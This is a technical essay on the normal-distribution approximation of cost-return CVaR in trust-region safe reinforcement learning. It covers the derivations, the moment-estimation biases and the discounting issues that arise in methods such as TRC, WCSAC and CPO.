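# The Gaussian approximation of cost tails in trust-region CVaR reinforcement learning

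## Limiting the worst episodes, and why a normal distribution was assumed

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost signal that measures harm or danger, and requires the agent to keep this cost low while it pursues the reward. Most methods limit the average cost over all episodes, but some limit the average over only the worst ones. This second average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure taken from financial risk management.

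Trust-region CVaR methods change the agent's behaviour in small steps and predict each step's effect on CVaR before taking it. The prediction assumes that the total cost of an episode follows a normal distribution, which its mean and variance determine completely. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, trained simulated robots this way and tested the result on a real one. Later that year, their *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* adapted the method to reuse data that earlier versions of the agent had gathered.

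### Costs, returns and limits

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward and a nonnegative cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. For example, a robot crossing a room might earn reward for approaching its goal and incur a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard zone.

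The cost return is the discounted sum of costs over one trajectory:

$$C_\pi=c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies below 1, so that later costs count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost incurred a hundred steps from now has about 37% of its full weight. The cost return is a random variable, because the starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's responses can all vary from one run to the next.

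Most evaluations instead report the episode cost, the undiscounted sum of costs over one complete episode, which is on a different scale from the cost return. If costs are spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, an episode cost of 15 corresponds to a cost return of about 1.5.

The classical safety constraint is $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C_\pi]$ is the mean cost return and $d$ is the limit. Kim and Oh state their limit per step and divide it by $1-\gamma$ to get a limit on the cost return. Their per-step limit of 0.025 allows a cost return of 2.5 if $\gamma=0.99$.

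### Two policies with the same mean cost

Kim and Oh motivate CVaR with an example of two policies whose cost returns are normal with the same mean but different variances, in an environment where the agent fails if the total cost passes some level. If both means are 20, the standard deviations are 2 and 6, and failure occurs above 30, the steadier policy fails less than once in a million episodes and the other fails about once in 21. Both policies satisfy the constraint $J_C(\pi)\le 20$, so the optimizer will select the erratic one if it earns slightly more reward.

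A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes, even when costs are not normally distributed. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a small CMDP with two-step episodes, where moving brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and staying put brings neither. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean episode cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit. Trained agents can show a similar gap between mean and tail. On one navigation task, the agent with the lower mean episode cost (14.3, against 16.3) had a much higher average cost over its worst tenth of episodes (141.8, against 58.3).

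### CVaR, and a warning about α

CVaR averages the worst outcomes only. Let $\alpha$ be the tail fraction, the share of outcomes to average, so that $\alpha=0.1$ means the worst 10%. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_X^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of $X$, the level that $X$ stays at or below with probability $u$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. The quantile at which the tail begins, $F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, has its own name, value at risk. It marks the edge of the tail and carries no information about how bad things get beyond it.

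Reinforcement learning papers usually write CVaR as a conditional expectation, the mean of $X$ given that $X$ reaches the quantile. For continuous distributions this comes to the same thing. For costs that are often exactly zero it does not. Suppose 95% of episodes cost nothing and 5% cost 40, with $\alpha=0.1$. The 90% quantile is then 0. Conditioning on $X\ge 0$ gives 2, the plain mean, and conditioning on $X>0$ gives 40. The integral gives 20, which is right: half of the worst tenth costs 40 and the other half costs nothing. An equivalent expression that handles such lumps correctly is

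$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_\nu\left(\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(X-\nu,0)]\right).$$

As Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, point out, it holds for any real-valued random variable.

In what follows, $\alpha$ always means the tail fraction, but the sources use the symbol differently. Norton and colleagues follow the convention in finance and use it for the confidence level, so their CVaR averages the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does the same. Kim and Oh's first paper uses $\alpha$ for the tail fraction, but their off-policy paper defines CVaR with a factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ and, a few lines later, computes it with $1/\alpha$. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement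 Learning* (2025) makes the same switch.

### What a trust-region method needs to know

A trust-region method repeats a short cycle. It runs the current policy $\pi_k$, records what happens, and uses the record to choose a new policy that promises more reward while staying close to the old one. The yardstick for closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a given state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi_k(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

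The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from $\pi_k$, averaged over visited states, is at most a small number $\delta$. Off-policy TRC sets $\delta$ to 0.001.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought cost limits into this scheme. Their method, CPO, has to decide whether a candidate policy would respect the limit, and nobody has run the candidate yet. Running every candidate to find out would defeat the purpose. CPO therefore replaces the candidate's mean cost return with a surrogate, an estimate that needs only data from the old policy:

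$$J_C(\pi)\;\approx\;J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right].$$

Here $A_C(s,a)$ is the cost advantage, which is the old policy's expected cost after taking $a$ in state $s$ minus its average cost from $s$. The ratio reweights the recorded actions, so an action the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The surrogate is approximate because the states still come from the old policy's visits. Its value and gradient are correct at $\pi=\pi_k$ and it stays accurate nearby, so the method keeps its steps small.

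The solver then simplifies the problem further. *CSPO* (2026) restates this step in describing CPO as a related algorithm. The solver chooses the change in parameters, $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$, that maximizes $g^\top\Delta$ subject to $b^\top\Delta\le -c$ and $\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$. Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, $c$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is safe), and the matrix $H$ approximates the KL divergence. The calculation uses only the number $c$ and the gradient $b$ from the safety constraint.

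The mean cost return is a sum of expected costs over steps, and the surrogate relies on this. CVaR can't be broken down this way, because a step's cost counts only if the whole episode is among the worst. Yet the solver needs a differentiable estimate of CVaR for policies that have never been run. In the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Oh lists this need to estimate the CVaR of any policy in the trust region as a drawback of the trust-region approach.

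One could estimate CVaR from samples by ranking the recorded episodes and averaging the costs of the worst, but the tail contains very few episodes. Off-policy TRC updates its policy every 1,000 steps, using 5,000 steps from a replay buffer of stored experience in three of its six tasks and 20,000 in the other three. In the navigation benchmark that Yang and colleagues use, a single episode can last 1,000 steps. At that length, the worst tenth of a 5,000-step batch is less than one episode, and the worst tenth of a 20,000-step batch is two. Kim and Oh compared TRC with two methods that estimate CVaR by sampling, and they suspected that the variance of those estimates made training unstable. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because both methods also used Lagrange multipliers (adjustable penalty weights on the cost), which Kim and Oh regard as unstable themselves.

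### The normal formula

If the cost return is normal, the difficulty disappears. Write it as $X=\mu+\sigma Z$, with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a standard normal variable $Z$. Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes are those with $Z$ above $q=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, so the average of $Z$ in the tail is

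$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Z>q]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_q^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz .$$

The derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$. The integrand is therefore the derivative of $-\varphi(z)$, and the integral equals $\varphi(q)$. By symmetry $\varphi(q)=\varphi(-q)=\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))$. Shifting and scaling back to $X$ gives the normal formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mu+k\sigma,\qquad k=\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}.$$

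Norton and colleagues reach the same result from a standard expression for the mean of a truncated normal variable. The normal factor $k$ depends on the tail fraction alone:

| Tail fraction α | Start of the tail, in standard deviations above the mean | Normal factor k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.125 | 1.150 | 1.647 |
| 0.1 | 1.282 | 1.755 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.063 |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 2.665 |

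For the two policies with mean 20, the formula gives a CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ of 23.5 for the steady policy and 30.5 for the erratic one. A CVaR limit of 25 would accept the steady policy and reject the erratic one.

Confusing the conventions for $\alpha$ causes a large error here. By symmetry, $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))$ has the same value at $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so a reader can tell which convention a formula follows only from its denominator. When $\alpha = 0.125$, dividing by $1-\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$ gives a factor of 0.235 instead of 1.647.

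What makes the formula so useful in a trust region is that it contains nothing but expectations. The variance is the second moment $J_S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C_\pi^2]$ minus the squared mean, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_\pi)\approx J_C(\pi)+k\sqrt{J_S(\pi)-J_C(\pi)^2}.$$

CPO already has a surrogate for $J_C$. Kim and Oh construct a matching one for $J_S$, and the whole expression becomes differentiable in the policy's parameters.

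Assuming a normal distribution removes most of CVaR's appeal, because two cost returns with the same mean and variance now receive the same CVaR, however different their tails. Changing $\alpha$ only changes the multiplier $k$. When $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are exactly right but the distribution is not normal, the gap between $\mu+k\sigma$ and the true CVaR is the shape error. Wrong estimates of $\mu$ or $\sigma$ cause a moment error, which would arise even if costs were normal.

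The assumption also affects how users choose $\alpha$. Both TRC papers use 0.125, and a footnote in the off-policy paper shows how to choose such a value. To keep violations below 25 in 1,000 steps with 95% probability, it recommends a per-step limit of 0.025 and the $\alpha$ for which $k$ equals $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, which is about 0.125. This works if costs are normal, because $\mu+1.645\sigma$ is then the 95% quantile. For other distributions, keeping even the true CVaR at the limit guarantees only that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most $\alpha$, or 12.5% instead of the intended 5%.

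### Where the assumption came from

This line of work first applied the normal assumption to rewards. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway, choosing actions by the CVaR of future reward. A critic, which is a neural network that predicts properties of future reward or cost, estimated the mean and variance of future reward for each state and action. They then calculated the CVaR with the formula for a normal distribution, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean because low rewards are the bad ones.

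They assumed a normal distribution mainly for computational reasons. The method needs a CVaR at every update, for every recorded state and action, and for many values of $\alpha$, because the network takes $\alpha$ as an input and learns a range of risk attitudes at once. They judged that estimating each CVaR by sampling would take too much computation.

Their printed factor is $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is correct only if $\alpha$ is a normal quantile rather than a probability. Substituting the probability $\alpha=0.1$ gives 0.735, but the correct value is 1.755. Zhang and Sjölund (2023) repeat the expression in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*. WCSAC and both TRC papers give the correct one.

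In an appendix, Tang and colleagues also defended the assumption on its merits. They conceded that a normal distribution has one peak and light tails, but argued that light tails are not a severe restriction in their simulator, where a fixed penalty of −50 for a collision limits the losses. They assumed normality only for the return from a particular state and action, so the return from a state, averaged over the actions the agent might take, could still have several peaks.

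Neither point does much to justify the Gaussian assumption, even for driving. A limit on losses rules out an endless tail, but it does not make the distribution bell-shaped. In the driving simulator that the defence was written for, the other cars behave at random, some ignoring the agent and some accelerating towards it. The same action in the same state can therefore lead either to a collision, worth −50, or to a completed turn, worth between 10 and 60, so the outcomes form two separate clusters.

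Yang and colleagues applied the approach to safety costs two years later. In their method, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), the safety critic estimates the mean and variance of the cost for each state and action. The dangerous tail is now the upper one, and Lagrange multipliers are used to keep its CVaR below the limit. They again justify the normal distribution by its closed-form CVaR and by the amount of computation needed to sample over long horizons.

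In TRC, Kim and Oh apply the normal assumption to the entire cost return, over all starting states, and justify it by practicality and by its common use in earlier work, including WCSAC. Tang and colleagues had defended the assumption partly because it applied to each state and action separately, which is no longer true in TRC. In TRC's simulated navigation tasks, hazards appear at random positions in every episode, so the cost return mixes easy layouts with hard ones. Suppose costs are normal with mean 4 in nine layouts out of ten and normal with mean 14 in the tenth, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The mixture has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.16. At $\alpha=0.1$ the normal formula gives a CVaR of 10.5, but the true CVaR is about 14, because the worst tenth of episodes consists almost entirely of hard layouts. The formula understates the CVaR by a quarter even though costs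 are exactly normal within each type of layout.

The bounded-loss half of the argument is not much stronger. In the same navigation tasks, the cost of a step is always below 1, so the cost return has a ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But that ceiling is forty times the limit Kim and Oh set, so the distribution can still have a long tail. In their training simulation for a wheeled robot, hitting an obstacle ends the episode and adds a cost equal to the number of steps remaining. Such a rule tends to produce a separate cluster of very high-cost episodes, which a single normal distribution describes poorly.

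Off-policy TRC kept the assumption unchanged, and Oh still teaches it in the slides. Several of the papers that adopted it also list replacing it as future work. Tang and colleagues suggested heavy-tailed or mixture distributions, and Zhang and Sjölund suggested a more general distribution. *DiffCVaR* (2026), a method for safe robot control, uses a mixture of normal distributions but applies the closed form to each component separately, because computing the mixture's exact CVaR would require a numerical search while the robot is running.

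## Estimating the mean and variance of the cost return

To use the normal formula, a method has to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the cost return from recorded steps. A moment error is an error in either estimate.

### Recursions for the first two moments

Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected cost return from state $s$, and let $S_C(s)$ be the expected square of that cost return. Write the cost return as $c+\gamma C'$, where $c$ is the next cost and $C'$ is the cost return from the next state $s'$. Averaging gives the usual recursion for the mean:

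$$V_C(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[c+\gamma V_C(s')\right].$$

For the second moment, square first and average afterwards. The square is $c^2+2\gamma c\,C'+\gamma^2C'^2$. Once $s'$ is fixed, $C'$ no longer depends on $c$, so its average $V_C(s')$ can take its place in the middle term:

$$S_C(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[c^2+2\gamma c\,V_C(s')+\gamma^2S_C(s')\right].$$

The variance from $s$ is then $S_C(s)-V_C(s)^2$. Nothing here requires a normal distribution. Both recursions are exact for any costs with a finite variance.

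Matthew Sobel, who derived these equations in 1982, also found a recursion for the variance itself. It follows from the law of total variance, by which the variance of a quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. Grouping by what happens at the next step gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}\left(c+\gamma V_C(s')\right)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s')\right].$$

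Many later methods nevertheless estimate the second moment and subtract the squared mean. One reason, given in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013), is that the equations for the mean and the second moment are linear in the two unknowns, so existing theory about learning from successive steps applies to them, whereas the variance equation contains the square of $V_C$. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) adds that Sobel's variance equation lacks monotonicity. Raising the expected cost of one possible next state can lower the variance if it brings that cost closer to those of the other states. The recursion for the second moment is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to the right answer from any initial guess.

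CVaR has no equally convenient recursion. Tang and colleagues derive one in an appendix for the CVaR given by the Gaussian formula, but they assume that the policy and the environment are deterministic. Under those conditions the return from a given state and action has no variance, so its CVaR equals its mean.

### The second moment as an average over visited states

A trust-region method needs the second moment in a form that it can estimate from the states an agent visits. Kim and Oh get there by applying the recursion over and over from the starting state. Each application multiplies the weight by $\gamma^2$, so they average over visited states with a double discount. In this distribution, written $d_2^\pi$, the state at step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma^2)\gamma^{2t}$, and the weights of all steps add up to 1. The second moment is then

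$$J_S(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2^\pi}\left[c^2+2\gamma c\,V_C(s')\right].$$

The mean has the same form, with $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma^2$ and the plain cost $c$ in the brackets. The second moment is therefore the mean return of a modified cost with discount factor $\gamma^2$. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) had already used this to compare the variances of two policies.

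With $\gamma=0.99$, half the weight of the ordinary discounted distribution falls on the first 69 steps, while half the weight of $d_2^\pi$ falls on the first 35. Later costs still affect the second moment, but mostly through $V_C(s')$, which a critic has to predict.

### A worked example

Suppose every step costs 1 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, independently of all other steps, and $\gamma=0.99$. The state carries no information about future costs, so $V_C$ has the same value $V$ in every state. It satisfies $V=0.01+0.99V$, so the mean cost return is 1.

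The expected squared cost of a step is 0.01, since $1^2=1$, and the cross term is $2\times0.99\times0.01\times1=0.0198$. Therefore

$$J_S=\frac{0.01+0.0198}{1-0.9801}=\frac{0.0298}{0.0199}=1.4975.$$

Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 0.4975 and a standard deviation of 0.705. At $\alpha=0.1$ the normal formula gives a CVaR of 2.24.

The example also shows how Sobel's formula can give a badly wrong variance. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) warns that the formula, in its original form, holds only if the reward is a fixed function of the state. Replacing the random cost here with its average of 0.01 gives a variance of zero, because every state then has the same cost. The formula works if the state records whether the current step incurs a cost. The expected cost return is then 0.99 from a state without a cost and 1.99 from a state with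 one, and the variance from either is 0.4876. This leaves out the variance between the two expected returns, 0.0099, which matters if an episode can start in either kind of state.

When the variance is computed by subtracting the squared mean from the second moment, overestimating the average cost can make the policy look safer. If the estimated mean is 5% too high and the second moment is exact, the standard deviation falls to 0.63 and the CVaR to 2.15. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) avoids the subtraction by learning the variance directly, and proves that an inexact value function then causes only a proportional error in the variance.

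### Advantages for the squared cost

To predict how a policy change affects $J_S$, TRC also needs to know which actions raise the second moment. Kim and Oh define the squared-cost advantage $A_S(s,a)$ as the expected squared cost return after taking $a$ in $s$, minus $S_C(s)$. They estimate it from temporal-difference errors, which compare a critic's prediction at one step with what the next step reveals:

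$$\delta_t^S=c_t^2+2\gamma c_t\,V_C(s_{t+1})+\gamma^2S_C(s_{t+1})-S_C(s_t).$$

A single error is a noisy measure of an action's consequences, and it relies heavily on the critic. Kim and Oh therefore adapt generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard technique that adds up later errors with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_{S,t}=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}(\gamma^2\lambda)^{i-t}\,\delta_i^S.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the next step, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses the whole recorded trajectory. TRC uses $\lambda=0.97$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the weights halve about every 14 steps.

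The derivation compares an estimate that looks $k$ steps ahead with one that looks $k+1$ steps ahead. Squaring the longer sum produces the extra term $2\gamma^kG\,\delta^C$, where $G$ is the discounted cost so far and $\delta^C$ is the error of the mean-cost critic at the new step. If that critic is exact, the term averages to zero, and Kim and Oh omit it. With a trained critic it may not, because a robot with 16 distance readings can't always tell a crowded layout from an open one. If robots that have already incurred a lot of cost then incur more than the critic predicts, $G$ and $\delta^C$ are positively correlated, and omitting the term makes the estimated second moment too small.

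### A loss function that shrinks the variance

Besides the advantages, the method has to train the network that predicts $S_C$. Kim and Oh build a target $T$ for each visited state by adding the current prediction to $\hat A_S$, and then minimize

$$S+T-2\sqrt{ST}=\left(\sqrt S-\sqrt T\right)^2,$$

where $S$ is the network's output. The expression comes from Tang and colleagues, who wanted to measure the distance between two normal distributions. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. Tang and colleagues, and later WCSAC, use it with variances in place of $S$ and $T$. TRC keeps the form but inserts second moments.

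This works if the target is exact. But a target built from one recorded trajectory is noisy, and the network has to settle on a compromise between many different values of $T$. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $\sqrt S$ to zero gives $\sqrt S=\mathbb{E}[\sqrt T]$, so the best prediction is

$$S^*=\left(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt T]\right)^2=\mathbb{E}[T]-\mathrm{Var}(\sqrt T).$$

The network learns a value below the correct one, $\mathbb{E}[T]$, whenever the target $T$ varies. If $T$ is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the network learns 1, although the mean is 2. More data does not help, because the loss is minimized at the wrong value.

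If the target is the squared cost return of a full rollout, $T=C^2$, then $\sqrt T=C$ because costs are never negative, and the network learns $S^*=(\mathbb{E}[C])^2$. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance estimate of zero, so the Gaussian CVaR formula returns the mean for every value of $\alpha$.

The same thing happens at the opposite extreme, with a one-step target. Suppose the network predicts $S_C=V_C^2$, meaning zero variance. The target is then $c^2+2\gamma c\,V_C(s')+\gamma^2V_C(s')^2$, which is the square of $c+\gamma V_C(s')$. Its square root averages $V_C(s)$, so training leaves the prediction unchanged. With nonnegative costs, this is also the only prediction at which training can converge.

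TRC's targets lie between these extremes. Even at $\lambda=1$ they differ from $C^2$, because the cross term uses the critic's average $V_C(s')$ instead of the costs that followed. For the example with a 1% chance of cost, it is possible to work out where the network settles if the mean-cost critic is exact and training continues long enough:

| Target for the second moment | Learned second moment | Implied standard deviation | Normal formula at α = 0.125 |
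|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.4975 | 0.705 | 2.16 |
| One step ahead (λ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| TRC's setting (λ = 0.97) | about 1.20 | about 0.45 | about 1.74 |
| Whole trajectory with critic (λ = 1) | about 1.10 | about 0.31 | about 1.51 |
| Squared cost return, $T=C^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

At TRC's own setting, the estimated standard deviation is more than a third too low. The size of the error depends on how much randomness remains given the state the network receives. Tang and colleagues note that MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind many robot benchmarks, is deterministic, which removes one source of randomness. The policy's random actions and the robot's limited sensors are still sources of it.

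Kim and Oh tested the three values of $\lambda$ on a navigation task. Training with $\lambda=1$ gave a similar score to training with $\lambda=0.97$ but caused more constraint violations, which they attributed to noisier targets. Training with $\lambda=0$ gave the lowest score, which they attributed to bias in the policy gradient. The loss may also have contributed, since a method that underestimates the standard deviation will allow more cost. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because $\lambda$ also affects the estimates for reward and mean cost.

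### Where the error reaches the constraint

The effect of the shrinkage depends on how a method uses the network's output. Advantages compare actions, so if $S_C$ is too low by the same amount in every state, they all shift equally and the gradient stays the same. Errors that differ between states do more harm. But the level of the second moment also goes directly into the CVaR, which determines whether the current policy counts as safe.

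WCSAC is fully exposed. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, an extended account of the method, train a variance network with the square-root loss and insert its output directly into the normal formula. Their target for a state and action is

$$T=\left(c+\gamma Q_C(s',a')\right)^2-Q_C(s,a)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s',a'),$$

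where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the expected cost return after taking $a$ in $s$. Averaged over next states and actions, this is Sobel's variance equation, and it is correct. But the agent has no model of the environment, and each recorded step supplies only one next state. In the example, 99% of steps bring no cost and a target slightly below the current variance. The other 1% bring a target almost 3 higher, and taking the square root flattens that jump. If the implementation replaces negative targets with zero, the learned standard deviation falls below 0.02, when it should be 0.705.

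This may partly explain why the normal version of WCSAC stayed above its cost limits on two harder navigation tasks. It can't be the whole reason, because the version with $\alpha=1$, which ignores the variance, also exceeded them.

Off-policy TRC largely avoids the problem. Kim and Oh train its second-moment network with an ordinary squared error, which is minimized at $\mathbb{E}[T]$, and use the network only for advantages. They compute the levels $J_C$ and $J_S$ from fresh rollouts of the current policy, averaging over visited states. The mean-cost critic still affects the second-moment estimate through the cross term, which supplies two thirds of the second moment in the example. If that critic is 10% too low and $J_C$ is exact, the estimated standard deviation is about 11% too low.

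The published algorithm for the original, on-policy TRC calculates the advantages and then updates the policy, without specifying how it obtains the current value of $J_S$. Kim and Oh define $J_S$ as the average of $S_C$ over starting states, which suggests reading it from the network, but their expression for rollouts would work equally well. In the example, the formula gives either 1.74 or 2.16 depending on this choice, so the same policy could pass or fail a limit of 2. rllab-snu's *Reinforcement Learning*, the laboratory's list of public code, links to an implementation of each method. Anyone building on the on-policy version should check this step before trusting its CVaR.

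### Variance within and between starting states

Even with perfect estimates, TRC and WCSAC would put different variances into the formula. TRC averages $V_C$ and $S_C$ over all starting states before subtracting. WCSAC subtracts separately for each state and action. The law of total variance connects the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C_\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(C_\pi\mid s_0,a_0)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[C_\pi\mid s_0,a_0]\right).$$

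WCSAC's networks estimate the conditional variance inside the first term. Only TRC includes the second term, which measures how much the expected cost varies across starting situations.

In the earlier example, there are nine easy layouts (mean cost 4) for every hard one (mean cost 14). The variance is 1 within layouts and 9 between them, and TRC uses the total of 10. At $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is 5.8 for easy layouts and 15.8 for hard ones. Averaging these over layouts gives 6.8, less than half the true CVaR of about 14 over all episodes.

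The average matters because WCSAC uses it to enforce the cost limit. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe only if the CVaR stays below the limit at every state it visits, but during training WCSAC adjusts a single Lagrange multiplier by comparing the limit with the CVaR averaged over recorded states. If that average reflected the mix of layouts, a limit of 7 would let the multiplier fall, even though every hard layout has a cost of about twice the limit.

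Yang and colleagues also draw these states from the whole replay buffer, not just from the beginnings of episodes. They argue that this is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each visited state can then count as a starting state. They report that it also works well in practice outside those conditions.

TRC's variance covers every source of variation, but makes the normal assumption less plausible. WCSAC's variance doesn't capture the tail over whole episodes. This can be reasonable for choosing an action, since a robot already in a hard layout can't switch to an easy one. But TRC's variance is the relevant one for a guarantee about the worst tenth of all episodes.

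### Discounted costs and whole episodes

Both methods constrain the cost return, while users usually care about the episode cost. Yang and colleagues convert an episode limit $d$ into a discounted limit

$$\bar d=\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T_{\max}}\,d,$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $T_{\max}$ its maximum. With $\gamma=0.99$ and full episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5, the same as TRC's. The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. Yang and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true and that costs are often absent early on.

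Even when costs are spread evenly, the conversion is correct only for the mean, not for the tail. With a 1% chance of cost at each of 1,000 steps, the episode cost has mean 10 and standard deviation 3.15. The conversion divides both by 10. This gives a mean of 1, which matches the cost return, but a standard deviation of 0.315, which is less than half of the cost return's 0.705. Discounting concentrates the total on fewer steps, so random variation averages out less. At $\alpha=0.1$, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 15.5 for the episode cost, but converting the discounted CVaR back gives 22.4, so the discounted constraint is stricter than the user intended. By contrast, if some layouts have a higher cost rate throughout the episode, discounting scales that difference by the same factor as the mean.

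The gap also affects reported results. In TRC's experiments, Kim and Oh count entries into hazard regions per episode, divide by episode length, and apply the normal formula to those undiscounted figures. For the example policy at $\alpha=0.125$, this would give a CVaR of 0.0152 per step, while the training constraint would use 0.0216 for the same behaviour. A reported CVaR below the limit of 0.025 is therefore weaker evidence that the training constraint held than it appears.

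Late costs cause the opposite error. Suppose one episode in ten has no cost for 900 steps and then a cost of 1 at each of the last 100, while the other nine have no cost at all. The worst tenth of episodes then have a total cost of 100 each. But the discounted cost return of such an episode from its starting state is about 0.0075, which any practical limit would allow. Yang and colleagues answer that their method looks ahead from every state in the replay buffer, so it detects the danger from states near step 900. But those states are a small part of the buffer, and the multiplier responds to the average. TRC defines its moments from the starting state, where discounting reduces these costs to almost nothing. An implementation that weights all recorded steps equally, instead of by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma^{2t}$, would count them, but its mean and variance would then describe a return that starts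 at a random point in the episode.

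## Bounding the mean and variance while the policy changes

To choose an update, TRC has to predict the mean and second moment of policies that nobody has run. Each prediction consists of a surrogate and a penalty, which is a worst-case allowance for the surrogate's error. The penalty grows with the distance between the two policies, which Kim and Oh measure by total variation:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\right|.$$

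If the old policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 1.5% of the time, the total variation distance between them is 0.005. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the policies.

### The mean

For the mean, TRC takes over CPO's surrogate, written here as $J_C^\pi(\pi')$. Let $\bar A_C(s)$ be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. The exact change in mean cost is

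$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\bar A_C(s)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that the new policy visits. The surrogate is the same expression with the old policy's states, $d^\pi$. Its error therefore depends on two things: how far the two state distributions differ, and how large the average advantage of the new policy's actions is. Both shrink as the policies approach each other, because the old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Halving the policy change cuts the error to about a quarter.

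Achiam and colleagues turn this into a bound:

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C^\pi(\pi')+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right],\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s\left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C(s,a)]\right|.$$

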